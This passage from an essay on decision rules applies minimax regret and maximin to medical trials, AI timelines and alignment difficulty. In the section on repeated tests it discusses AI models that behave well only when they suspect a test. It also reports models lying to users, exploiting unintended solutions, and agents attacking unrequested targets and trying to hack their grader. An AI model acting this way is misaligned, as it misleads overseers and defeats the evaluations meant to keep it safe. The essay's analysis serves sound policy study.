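| Sell now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Sell after one period | 5 | 5 | −7 | −7 | 14 |
| Sell early only after a rise | 5 | 5 | 4 | −16 | 16 |
| Sell early only after a fall | 19 | 1 | −7 | −7 | 11 |
| Hold to the end | 19 | 1 | 4 | −16 | 16 |

The best plan is to sell early only after a fall. But once the price falls, the investor can no longer sell at the original price, so the best result still available if the price falls again is −7 instead of 0. This reduces the regret from holding from 16 to 9. Selling still has a regret of 11, so the investor holds.

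Reconsidering the plan also removes the value of the evidence. An investor who could not see the first price change would do best to sell after one period, with a largest regret of 14. Seeing the price change lowers this to 11 for an investor who keeps to the plan. An investor who reconsiders holds after either a rise or a fall, so the price change doesn't affect what they do.

### Would a regret minimiser refuse free information?

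Someone who has no probabilities for the states, and whose options all stay open, has no reason to refuse free information. Ruling out states cannot raise their maximum regret, so even if they apply the rule again after each result, their average regret in every state never exceeds the original maximum. The information may still be worthless, as the trial was for the hospital that reconsidered after seeing the result.

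The answer changes for someone who has probabilities for some events but not others. Suppose a person can take 4 for certain or take a bet that pays 10 if a ball drawn from an urn with 30 red and 70 black balls is red, and nothing otherwise. The expected regret is $0.3\times6=1.8$ for taking the 4 and $0.7\times4=2.8$ for betting, so they take the 4.

Suppose somebody also draws a ball from a second urn, with red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and offers to say whether the two balls match. A match means that the first ball is red if the second urn is all red, and black if the second urn is all black. So after hearing that the balls match, the person can no longer put any limit on the probability that the first ball is red. The largest expected regret is now 6 for taking the 4 and 4 for betting, so they bet. They would also bet if the balls did not match.

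Whichever answer they hear, they give up a guaranteed 4 for a bet that was worth 3 on average. Someone who foresaw this would refuse to hear the answer, and would even pay to avoid it. Halpern and Leung give a similar example, in which a student plans to study on the second day but, once she learns whether the exam is hard, decides to play either way.

People may also avoid information because regret is unpleasant. In *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, Bonanno (2021) considers someone who feels regret only if they know they could have done better.

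| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | $10 | $10 | $2 | 20 |
| Option Y | $1 | $30 | $1 | 9 |
| Option Z | $4 | $18 | $7 | 12 |

Under the ordinary rule, the person chooses Y, but if they will learn only how much money they received, they choose X. When X pays $10, the true state might be state 1, where X was the best choice, so they feel no regret. Bonanno reviews experiments in which people behaved like this. In one, job recruits were more likely to accept a low offer if accepting meant they would never learn what their best alternative was worth.

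This is a poor argument against Savage's rule, because X falls $20 short in state 2 whether or not anybody finds out.

### Ways to stay consistent

The simplest remedy is to choose a plan in advance and keep to it, as Wald's theory assumes. A hospital can do this by publishing its rule before a trial begins. Keeping to a plan is harder for an investor who has just seen the price fall and has nobody to hold them to it.

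Another remedy is to keep measuring regret against options that are no longer available. The student who still counts the chance to study on both days has a largest regret of 6 if she studies on the second day and 9 if she plays, so she studies. The investor likewise sells after a fall. Halpern and Leung prove that this always prevents reversals when people learn nothing new. When people do learn something, counting lost options is still necessary to prevent them, but no longer sufficient.

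Many theorists consider it irrational to care about options that are no longer available. Hayashi shows that a person who ignores those options can be fully consistent only if their choices never depend on unchosen options, which rules out minimax regret and any milder rule based on regret.

People who use a set of possible probabilities can also avoid reversals if they keep counting lost options and the set meets a certain condition. Roughly, any view in the set about which news will arrive must be compatible with any view in the set about what would follow from that news. Halpern and Leung note that real beliefs often fail this condition. If people don't count lost options, avoiding reversals requires them to use a single probability distribution at every stage after the first, which makes them Bayesians from then on.

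Finally, a person can plan around their own future choices. The student who knows she won't keep to her original plan of studying tomorrow compares only studying on both days, where her largest regret is 8, and playing on both days, where it is 9, so she starts studying today. This avoids an unpleasant surprise, but her largest regret is still higher than the 6 she would have had by keeping to the plan.

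### Which states, and which scale?

Under minimax regret, one remote possibility can change the decision. Suppose the hospital adds a state in which the new treatment cures nobody. The new treatment's share then falls from 67% to 44%, and the value of a perfect test rises from 0.133 to 0.222. These changes are the same however unlikely the new state is, as long as the hospital considers it possible.

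Most additions to the list of possibilities have no effect, because only the largest advantage of each treatment matters. If the hospital already thinks the cure rate could be as low as 30%, adding 40% to the list changes nothing. But people usually know least about the extreme possibilities, and disagree most about whether to include them.

Manski accepts that the list of states is subjective, and notes that planners may choose the states and the welfare measure partly to make the calculations manageable. He recommends that anyone who relies on a simplified model test the resulting decision against every state they think possible, not just those in the model. This guards against a list that is too short, but doesn't settle which remote possibilities belong on it.

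Minimax regret does have one advantage over giving every state the same probability, which is that splitting a state into several with the same payoffs doesn't affect the choice. A hospital that used equal probabilities would choose the new treatment if it listed one bad state and one good one. If it split the bad state into three, according to the weather for instance, the good state's probability would fall from one half to one quarter, and the hospital would go back to the old treatment.

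Rules that rank two actions without regard to the other options have a drawback too. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), if such a rule satisfies a few mild axioms and is unaffected by merging states with equal payoffs, it can take account only of each action's best and worst results. An action that pays 0, 0 and 1 in three states then ties with one that pays 0, 1 and 1, even though the second is never worse and sometimes better. Minimax regret can break this tie because it compares the actions state by state, though they still tie if both have a larger regret in another state. A decision maker can avoid such ties by removing dominated actions first.

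The choice also depends on how people measure welfare. In Bonanno's example, a person who measures welfare in dollars chooses Y. If they instead measure it as the square root of the dollar amount, the largest regrets become 2.3 for X, 2.2 for Y and 1.2 for Z, so they choose Z. Under maximin, someone who can't mix options chooses Z on either scale, because they only need to know which result is worst.

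Expected welfare also depends on the scale, so this objection isn't specific to regret. The usual answer is to derive the scale from a person's choices between gambles with known probabilities. That works for one person, but a government also has to decide how much a cure is worth compared with a side effect or a dollar.

### Are rough probabilities better than none?

Bayesians object that people nearly always know something about which states are more likely, and that minimax regret makes them ignore it. Suppose the hospital's doctors think the good state is about 80% likely. They would expect to cure 78% of patients by giving everyone the new treatment, but only about 69% by giving it to two thirds. The hospital gives up 9 percentage points in expected cures to reduce its maximum regret from 0.2 to 0.133.

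Savage explained his own turn to probabilities in his 1972 preface, writing that the careful study of undominated plans "leads almost inexorably to the recognition of personal probabilities". When there are finitely many states and mixing is possible, every undominated plan maximises expected welfare for some assignment of probabilities to the states. For the hospital's two-thirds split, those probabilities are the least favourable prior, which reflects the sizes of the possible mistakes and not anything the doctors know about the treatment. A Bayesian would object that people who are going to act as if they had probabilities should use the ones they believe.

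The statistician James Berger went further and called it "bizarre" to judge a plan by its average performance over data that never arrived, when one could use the data that did. Manski replies that anyone designing a study has to consider data they haven't seen yet, a point Berger accepted. Manski also doubts that people can usually give credible probabilities. Bayesians have proposed standard probabilities for such cases, but they disagree on which to use, and the choice affects the decision.

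In Halpern and Leung's robot example, the decision depends on smaller differences in probability than anyone can judge. If the robot considers one broken cupcake and ten broken cupcakes equally likely, checking is worthwhile. But it goes back without checking if the probability of ten is 51%, and continues without checking if the probability of one is 51%.

A Bayesian can answer that such a close decision hardly matters. At 51%, checking instead of taking the best action lowers the expected payoff by about 100, when 10,000 or more is at stake. This is a good answer if the designers know that the probability is between 49% and 51%. But if they can say only that it is between 20% and 80%, a robot that acts on 51% could lose thousands.

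### Giving regret different weights

Several rules use the probabilities people can defend without requiring a single figure. One is to list a range of probabilities and minimise the largest expected regret over it. *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi, 2008) gives axioms for this rule, which includes minimax regret and expected welfare as special cases.

For the hospital, a range of probabilities for the good state changes the choice only if the whole range lies on one side of one third, where the two treatments tie. If the doctors put the probability between 50% and 90%, the new treatment is better throughout the range, and everyone gets it. If they put it between 20% and 80%, the best choice is still the two-thirds split, as it would be if they had no probabilities at all.

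A range of probabilities also needs sharp limits. Halpern and Leung ask why someone should treat one probability as entirely possible and another just beyond it as impossible. They propose giving each possible probability distribution a weight between 0 and 1, with 1 for the most plausible, and multiplying each action's expected regret under that distribution by the weight. The person then chooses the action with the smallest maximum weighted regret. If the hospital gives a weight of 0.1 to the state in which the new treatment cures nobody, its regret for using the new treatment in that state counts as 0.05 instead of 0.5, which is too small to affect the split.

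The weights also change as evidence arrives, in proportion to how well each possibility predicted it. Suppose the hospital starts with a weight of 1 on both the good state and the bad state, and runs its trial that is right 80% of the time. An unfavourable result is four times as likely in the bad state, so the good state's weight falls to one quarter. If $\delta$ is the share of patients who get the new treatment, the weighted regrets are

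$$0.2\,\delta\quad\text{and}\quad 0.25\times0.4\,(1-\delta),$$

which are equal when $\delta$ is one third. After a favourable result, the same calculation gives a share of 89%.

| Hospital's approach | Share after an unfavourable result | Share after a favourable result | Maximum regret | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies minimax regret afresh | 67% | 67% | 0.133 | 0 |
| Applies weighted regret afresh | 33% | 89% | 0.089 | 0.044 |
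| Keeps to the best plan | 17% | 100% | 0.067 | 0.067 |

Weighting therefore recovers two thirds of the trial's value for a hospital that can't commit to a plan. With more data from a stable source, nearly all the weight moves to the possibility closest to the truth, and the hospital ends up maximising expected welfare.

The weights do not remove every problem. The choice still depends on unchosen options, and the student who abandons her plan regardless of the news is using weighted regret. Someone also has to choose the starting weights. Giving every possibility a weight of 1 brings back the question of which possibilities to list, while unequal weights require judgements of plausibility much like those people turned to minimax regret to avoid. These judgements can be rougher than probabilities, though. For example, any weight below 0.4 on the state in which the new treatment cures nobody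 would leave the hospital's original split unchanged.

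## How do the two rules value evidence about when transformative AI will arrive?

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach some transformative level of ability. Many informed people assign probabilities to possible dates, but their estimates differ by decades, and a government planning for AI has no agreed way to choose among them. Timelines are therefore a natural case for decision rules that don't use probabilities.

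### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives some of the latest dates. In April and May, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. It asked when most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

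Others expect transformative AI much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the 10 November forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a small group that models AI progress. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published his own forecast three days later in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He also interviewed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in *Paul Christiano* (2026) and the more sceptical Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord gives a very wide range in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

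| Forecaster | What AI will be able to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform 90th-percentile professionals in mainly non-physical work | Median 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
| Erdil, interviewed by Patel | Automate all work | Median 2040 |
| Ord | Take over the world if its goals were bad, and double the pace of science | Median 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
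| Patel | Match the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | Overthrow the government | 1 in 3 chance within a year |

The last two forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But people in the same organisation who look at the same data also reach very different conclusions.

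Erdil disagrees with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, mainly about the likelihood of a "software-only singularity". This is a feedback loop in which better AI systems make AI research more efficient without more computing power, and so produce still better systems. It might compress ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks there is a 10–20% chance of this in the next three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it is more than 50% likely.

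Forecasters have also changed their minds quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automating software engineering at a leading AI company from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR's estimates mean AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this by November below 4%. They all now think an AI that could replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

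The institute's survey came before METR's report, and its panel has tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it the most, followed by experts, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. These results give good reason to doubt the 2050 median. They support the 2027 forecasts less strongly, because most of Todd's comparisons concern test scores and revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic output.

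### Prepare now or wait?

Suppose a government must decide whether to prepare for transformative AI now or wait. The numbers are invented for illustration. Preparing now leads to a loss of 3 whenever AI arrives. Waiting leads to a loss of 20 if AI arrives soon, because the government is caught unprepared, and a loss of 1 if it arrives late, because the government can prepare more cheaply once it knows more.

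| | Cost if soon | Cost if late | Regret if soon | Regret if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Wait | 20 | 1 | 17 | 0 |

Under maximin the government prepares, because this limits its cost to 3. With a perfect forecast, its cost would be 3 if AI were arriving soon and 1 if it were arriving late. The highest cost is still 3, so the forecast is worth nothing under maximin. The government would prepare even after a 99% reliable forecast of late arrival, for the same reason that Savage's ladder test failed to change the maximin choice.

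If the government can divide its effort, minimax regret puts 17/19 of it, or about 89%, into preparing. The maximum regret is then

$$\frac{17\times2}{17+2}\approx1.79,$$

which is the most it would pay for a perfect forecast.

This assumes that 89% of the effort provides 89% of the protection, which might not be true. If a thief needs only one unprotected computer to steal a dangerous AI system, securing most of the computers does little good. A government that must either prepare fully or wait would prepare. Its maximum regret would be 2, and a perfect forecast would be worth 2.

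As with the hospital's perfect test, the forecast's value depends mostly on the size of the smaller possible mistake, which here is preparing too early. If the loss from being caught unprepared were 200 instead of 20, the forecast's value would rise only from 1.79 to 1.98. If preparing cost 10 instead of 3, it would rise to 4.74. Good forecasts therefore matter more when precautions are expensive.

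Remote possibilities affect the value of evidence here too, as they did in the hospital example. If the government adds a state in which transformative AI never arrives and waiting causes no loss, the value of a perfect forecast rises to 2.55.

A government that used probabilities would prepare if the chance of early arrival was above 2/19, or about 11%. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If early arrival means before 2029, both should prepare. A perfect forecast would be worth more to Erdil. Its value is 1.6 to someone who gives early arrival a 20% chance, but only 1 to someone who gives it a 50% chance, because the second person is less likely to learn that preparing is unnecessary.

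Real forecasts are unreliable. If a forecast is right 80% of the time, whether AI arrives early or late, the minimax-regret plan is to prepare fully when it predicts early arrival and put 60% of the effort into preparing when it predicts late arrival. This lowers maximum regret to 1.36, so the forecast is worth 0.43, about a quarter as much as a perfect one. A government that can't divide its effort would ignore the forecast, because following it would produce a regret of 3.4 if AI arrived early.

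The government also has to commit to its plan before seeing the forecast. If it applied minimax regret again after reading METR's report, which did not rule out late arrival, it would still put 17/19 of its effort into preparing.

A government might be able to delay AI. The arrival date would then depend partly on the government's choice, so it couldn't be a state, which has to be something the choice can't affect. The government could instead treat the pace of AI progress without a slowdown as the state, and slowing down as one of its actions. The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues suit this approach because they assume no deliberate slowdown. Sarma and colleagues likewise want forecasters to estimate how timelines would change under different policies, because a government can't tell from a probability alone what its choices would achieve.

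### Research for early or late arrival

Suppose a funder is dividing money between safety research aimed at early arrival of transformative AI, which might improve the safety of current AI systems, and research aimed at late arrival, which might train students or start a new field. This example uses the same invented numbers as projects A and B earlier.

| Benefit | AI arrives soon | AI arrives late |
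|---|---|---|
| Work for early arrival | 10 | 2 |
| Work for late arrival | 0 | 8 |

As before, maximin divides the money equally and values a perfect forecast at 3. Minimax regret puts 62.5% of the money into work for early arrival and values the forecast at 3.75.

The forecast has value under maximin here because the two kinds of work do worst in different states, whereas both of the government's options do worst if AI arrives soon.

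The next table compares the values for both decisions. The last two rows are for people who maximise expected welfare.

| | Preparing: perfect forecast | Preparing: 80% forecast | Research: perfect forecast | Research: 80% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.96 |
| Minimax regret | 1.79 | 0.43 | 3.75 | 1.99 |
| 20% chance of early arrival | 1.60 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.64 |
| 50% chance of early arrival | 1.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.40 |

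For the research funder, the 80% forecast is worth almost the same under both worst-case rules. The disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo also matters more here. Work for early arrival has the higher expected benefit if the chance of early arrival is above 37.5%, so someone who puts that chance at 20% would spend all the money on work for late arrival, while someone who puts it at 50% would spend it all on work for early arrival.

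But the forecast can lose its value under maximin if early arrival also does harm that neither kind of research can prevent. Suppose this harm is 12, so the benefits in that state become −2 and −12. Under maximin, the funder now puts everything into work for early arrival, which guarantees at least −2. Even a perfect forecast can't raise that minimum, so it is worth nothing. The same is true for any unavoidable harm of 8 or more. Under minimax regret, the forecast is still worth 3.75.

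This is a realistic worry. Lifland and colleagues think AI companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. A funder who agreed, and who thought research could help only a little, might see no value in forecasts under maximin, even though the two kinds of work still help in different states.

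### What authors advise

Ord argues for planning with a broad probability distribution rather than a single date. He uses Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026, which implied a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next term, 13% in the third and 24% after that. By that forecast, a plan that considered only the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

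His reasoning uses expected value. For example, he estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact and that there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI arriving before then. The book keeps about 80% of its expected value, so writing it could still be an author's best option. He also notes that work on AI safety may be worth more now because fewer people are doing it, which favours projects that pay off quickly. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for timelines.

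Ord also recommends hedging, by which he means focusing on early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify. His reason is that people are least prepared for early arrival, so the advice does not depend on a worst-case rule, though it resembles one. He wants governments and academics to hedge more, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may neglect slower projects.

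With the funder's numbers, expected value never requires a mixture. Ord's mixed portfolio makes sense if each kind of work becomes less productive as more people do it, or if different people are suited to different work. Minimax regret recommends a mixture without either assumption.

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to construct scenarios, and to prepare for those that are plausible, consequential and demanding. They compare this with defence planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they consider it unlikely. They do not use a formal rule, but their approach resembles worst-case reasoning because it doesn't require agreed probabilities. Somebody still has to judge which scenarios are plausible enough to include.

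They also suggest that preparing for harder scenarios often produces tools that work in easier ones. This is true for the government, which wastes only 2 if it prepares for early arrival and AI arrives late. It is less true for the funder, whose work for early arrival achieves only a quarter of what the alternative would in that case.

Their support for better forecasting is easier to justify with minimax regret than with maximin. They want governments and foundations to pay for independent tests of AI systems and for checks on influential forecasting models. Under maximin, the government deciding whether to prepare would pay for none of this.

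Mowshowitz comes closest to a worst-case test. He rejects any plan that needs AI to arrive later than 2027, and any that would fail, with no fallback, if AI takes longer. He doesn't say how to compare plans that meet both conditions, or how much it is worth to learn when AI will arrive.

### Forecasts that come too late

Both illustrations assume that the forecast comes in time to act on it. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to disappear until transformative AI is almost here, when only hurried and crude responses will be possible. If no response could help by then, the forecast would be worthless under any rule.

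Suppose the government receives a perfect warning too late to prepare properly, but a hurried response can reduce the cost of early arrival from 20 to 12. Waiting for the warning has a regret of 9 if AI arrives soon, because preparing in advance would have cost only 3. Under minimax regret, the government should put 9/11 of its effort into preparing, which gives a maximum regret of 1.64. The late warning is worth 0.15, less than a tenth of what the same warning would be worth if it came in time.

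A late warning is more useful when safety measures take little time to introduce. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, aims for measures that the company could introduce quickly at any time, because timelines may be very short, so it concentrates on those that fit the way developers already train AI systems. The plan uses neither rule, but minimax regret can explain part of its appeal. If such measures reduced the loss from a hurried response from 12 to 5, the late warning would be worth 0.79 instead of 0.15. Under maximin it would still be worth nothing, because preparing in advance limits the loss to 3.

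How much warning a government needs depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues think that workforce policy can be adjusted after AI visibly affects jobs, but that safety and security measures should respond directly to new abilities, which can be dangerous before many people use them. They recommend deciding in advance what should trigger a review of the plan, which would also keep a government from reapplying minimax regret after every report. Their triggers include AI completing several-week software projects without help and AI automating more than half of AI research. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the second trigger might leave enough time to introduce measures already prepared, but not to train researchers or start a new field.

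## How do the two rules value evidence about how hard AI alignment is?

A government that knew when transformative AI would arrive would still have to decide whether to let developers build it. That decision depends largely on alignment difficulty, how hard it is to make advanced AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Researchers disagree about this at least as much as about arrival dates, and the possible losses are larger.

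### A small gain and a very large loss

Suppose a government can either pause AI development for good or let it proceed. The numbers are again invented for illustration.

| | Welfare if alignment is easy | Welfare if alignment is hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Proceed | 10 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

If the choice is all or nothing, both rules recommend pausing. Under maximin, no test has any value, because the guaranteed payoff is 0 with or without it. Under minimax regret, a perfect test is worth 10, which is the benefit the government would lose by pausing if alignment were easy.

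An imperfect test has to be very accurate to be worth anything. If a test is right 95% of the time, a government that follows it will proceed in 5% of the cases where alignment is hard, which gives a regret of $0.05\times1000=50$. Pausing whatever the test result limits regret to 10, so the test is worthless. If the test is right with probability $r$, following it has a maximum regret of $1000(1-r)$, which is below 10 only when $r$ is above 99%. At 99.9%, the test reduces maximum regret from 10 to 1, so it is worth 9.

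The last two columns are for governments that maximise expected welfare.

| Test is right | Maximin | Minimax regret | 10% chance that alignment is hard | 50% chance that alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 0 | 0 | 3.55 | 0 |
| 99% of the time | 0 | 0 | 7.91 | 0 |
| 99.9% of the time | 0 | 9.00 | 8.89 | 4.50 |
| Always | 0 | 10.00 | 9.00 | 5.00 |

Anyone who puts the chance of hard alignment between about 0.05% and 16% would place some value on the 95% test. Minimax regret is therefore more demanding here than a moderately worried person would be, although a perfect test is worth more under it than to either of the two governments that assign probabilities.

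A false alarm causes a regret of at most 10, while a false reassurance causes a regret of 1,000. A test that catches 99.9% of the hard cases but wrongly flags half of the easy ones has a maximum regret of 5, so it is worth 5. A test that is right 99% of the time in both states is worth nothing.

### Repeating a test that the model recognises

A government could try to strengthen a weak test by repeating it. If two runs of the 95% test are independent and the government proceeds only after two passes, the chance of false reassurance falls from 5% to 0.25%. Maximum regret falls to 2.5, so the two runs together are worth 7.5, even though a single run is worth nothing.

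This works only if the errors are independent. AI models sometimes suspect that they are being tested, and a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could pass every time. Let $h$ be the chance that a model does this when alignment is hard. After $n$ passes, the chance of false reassurance is

$$h+(1-h)\times0.05^n,$$

which never falls below $h$. The table gives the value of the tests under minimax regret.

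| Passes required | Independent runs | $h$ is 0.2% | $h$ is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 5.51 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.57 | 7.88 | 0 |
| 4 | 8.15 | 7.99 | 0 |

A fourth independent run lowers the value because the false alarms it adds outnumber the false reassurances it prevents. When $h$ is 2%, the regret from proceeding after any number of passes is at least 20, so no series of these tests is worth running. A government that put the chance of hard alignment at 10% would still value three runs at about 5.7.

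If nobody can put a limit on $h$, the states must include one in which alignment is hard but the model behaves in tests exactly as an aligned model would. Test results cannot distinguish this state from one in which alignment is easy. As with partial identification, more data of the same kind would not help, so under minimax regret such tests would be worth nothing, however many were run.

The government would need a different kind of evidence, such as tests that a model cannot tell apart from ordinary use, or a way to see how the model reaches its decisions. Seeing how a model reaches its decisions is difficult at present. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe the workings of current models as effectively opaque, because the training process, not an engineer, sets their hundreds of billions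 or trillions of numbers.

They also point to models that lie to users or exploit unintended solutions to tasks despite their developers' efforts. Such behaviour is good evidence that present methods don't reliably align present models, but it can't change the decision of a government that was going to pause anyway. To change its decision, that government would need trustworthy evidence that alignment is easy, and good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of that if the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

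Evidence of bad behaviour matters more to someone who would otherwise proceed. Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that work on preventing risks could keep up. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, he changed his mind partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them.

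Evidence about today's models may also be weak evidence about later ones. Ball reports that Amodei compared studying alignment risks in the models of 2023 to learning human psychology from bacteria. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can work on the actual system they are worried about. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If both predictions are right, the best evidence will become available when collecting it is most dangerous.

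### One failure can harm everyone

In the hospital's problem, dividing patients between treatments lowered maximum regret because each patient's treatment affected only that patient. Having some AI developers proceed while others pause may not lower it, since a system that escapes one developer's control could harm everyone.

| Share of development that proceeds | Welfare if easy | Welfare if hard, with separate failures | Welfare if hard, with a shared failure |
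|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.1 | −10 | −1,000 |
| 50% | 5 | −500 | −1,000 |
| All | 10 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

With separate failures, letting about 1% of development proceed gives a maximum regret of 9.9, slightly better than a complete pause. With a shared failure, letting 1% proceed is worse than letting everyone proceed, because it risks the same catastrophe for a hundredth of the benefit.

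Real cases probably lie between these columns. Suppose that each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if alignment is hard. The chance that at least one does is then 67%. Allowing only one developer to proceed cuts it to 20%, a large reduction but less than the fivefold one that separate failures would give.

The government could still mix by chance if it held a lottery with a 1% chance of letting everyone proceed. Lotteries are allowed in the minimax regret calculation, and they even give the 95% test some value, because proceeding with probability 17% after a pass and never after a failure lowers maximum regret from 9.9 to 8.4. But the lottery would be held only once. If it went wrong, no later cases could make up for the loss, and it is hard to imagine a government defending the decision to hold it.

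A pause by one country also achieves less when a failure anywhere would harm everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together without global enforcement, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. If others were certain to proceed and could cause the same catastrophe, a country would lose 1,000 in the hard state whether it paused or proceeded. Its own tests would then be worthless under either rule, unless it could use the results to persuade the others to stop or the delay allowed researchers to make the technology safer.

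### Staged release and temporary pauses

The analysis so far has given the government only two options, but it could also release a system in stages or pause for a limited time. The value of evidence depends on which options the decision maker has, as it did for Halpern and Leung's delivery robot.

Suppose a limited release would reveal whether alignment is hard. If it is, the release does damage of 4 before the developer withdraws the system. If it isn't, going slowly loses 1. The largest regret for the limited release is therefore 4, compared with 10 for a permanent pause, so minimax regret selects the limited release. Maximin still selects the pause, because the release might do damage of 4.

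This advantage disappears if, when alignment is hard, the limited release has more than about a 0.6% chance of causing the full catastrophe or failing to reveal the problem, because the largest regret then exceeds 10. Staged release is therefore most useful for problems that people can detect early and reverse.

A temporary pause helps if it produces better evidence or safer systems. Suppose each year of delay reduces the payoff by 1 when alignment is easy, and two years of research would produce a test that is right 99.9% of the time. Waiting for the test and then following it has a maximum regret of about 2, compared with 10 for a permanent pause. If researchers ended the two years with only the 95% test they started with, the government would have no better reason to proceed than before. Under maximin, a pause could last indefinitely, because the government would refuse to restart based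 on any test that might be wrong.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who can learn both by letting a company scale up a technology and by waiting. Scaling up is irreversible, while waiting delays the benefits. The regulator sometimes needs both, because some side effects appear only after a technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed.

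In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator has a probability that the technology is dangerous but doesn't know how much the company will learn privately or exactly how its interests differ from society's. The company gains relatively more from success, or suffers relatively less from failure, than society does. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee over these unknowns. At each date, the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows by then, and the company may go more slowly. The worst case is a company that knows no more than the regulator. If the company knows more and stays below the cap despite its greater appetite for risk, its caution cannot make society worse off on average.

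They also show that, when the technology has finitely many possible levels, this is the only policy that both has the best guarantee and would give the regulator no reason to abandon it later. This is useful because regret minimisers easily abandon their plans. But the regulator gets this property by using probabilities for the danger itself, and in the case of AI, those probabilities are what people disagree about most.

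### The criteria behind proposals to pause or slow down

Other proposals for pausing or pacing AI use criteria other than minimax regret. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation that would slow AI development. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can limit both the risk of catastrophe and the length of the delay. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has considered when regulators should use maximin for risks such as those from AI.

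| | Proposal | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Sunstein | Strong precautions against some catastrophes with unknown probabilities | Maximin, if it doesn't give up too much |
| Bostrom | Often a short pause once the first very capable systems exist | Expected length and quality of life for people now alive |
| Scher and colleagues | A worldwide halt until developers can proceed safely | A limit on the acceptable probability of extinction |
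| Amodei | Slower progress, with compulsory waiting periods | An informal balance of benefits, risks and foreign competition |
| Gan | A monthly limit on risk and a limit on delay | A guarantee at every level of research productivity that the regulator can't rule out |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | A speed limit that changes with new information | Expected welfare, in the worst case over what the company knows and wants |

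Sunstein starts from the philosopher John Rawls's view that maximin is reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could otherwise suffer something unacceptable. Sunstein doubts that anyone can say whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10% or 60%. But he points out that eliminating every worst case would sacrifice enormous gains in health, safety and income, and a society that did this for every conceivable catastrophe could impoverish itself.

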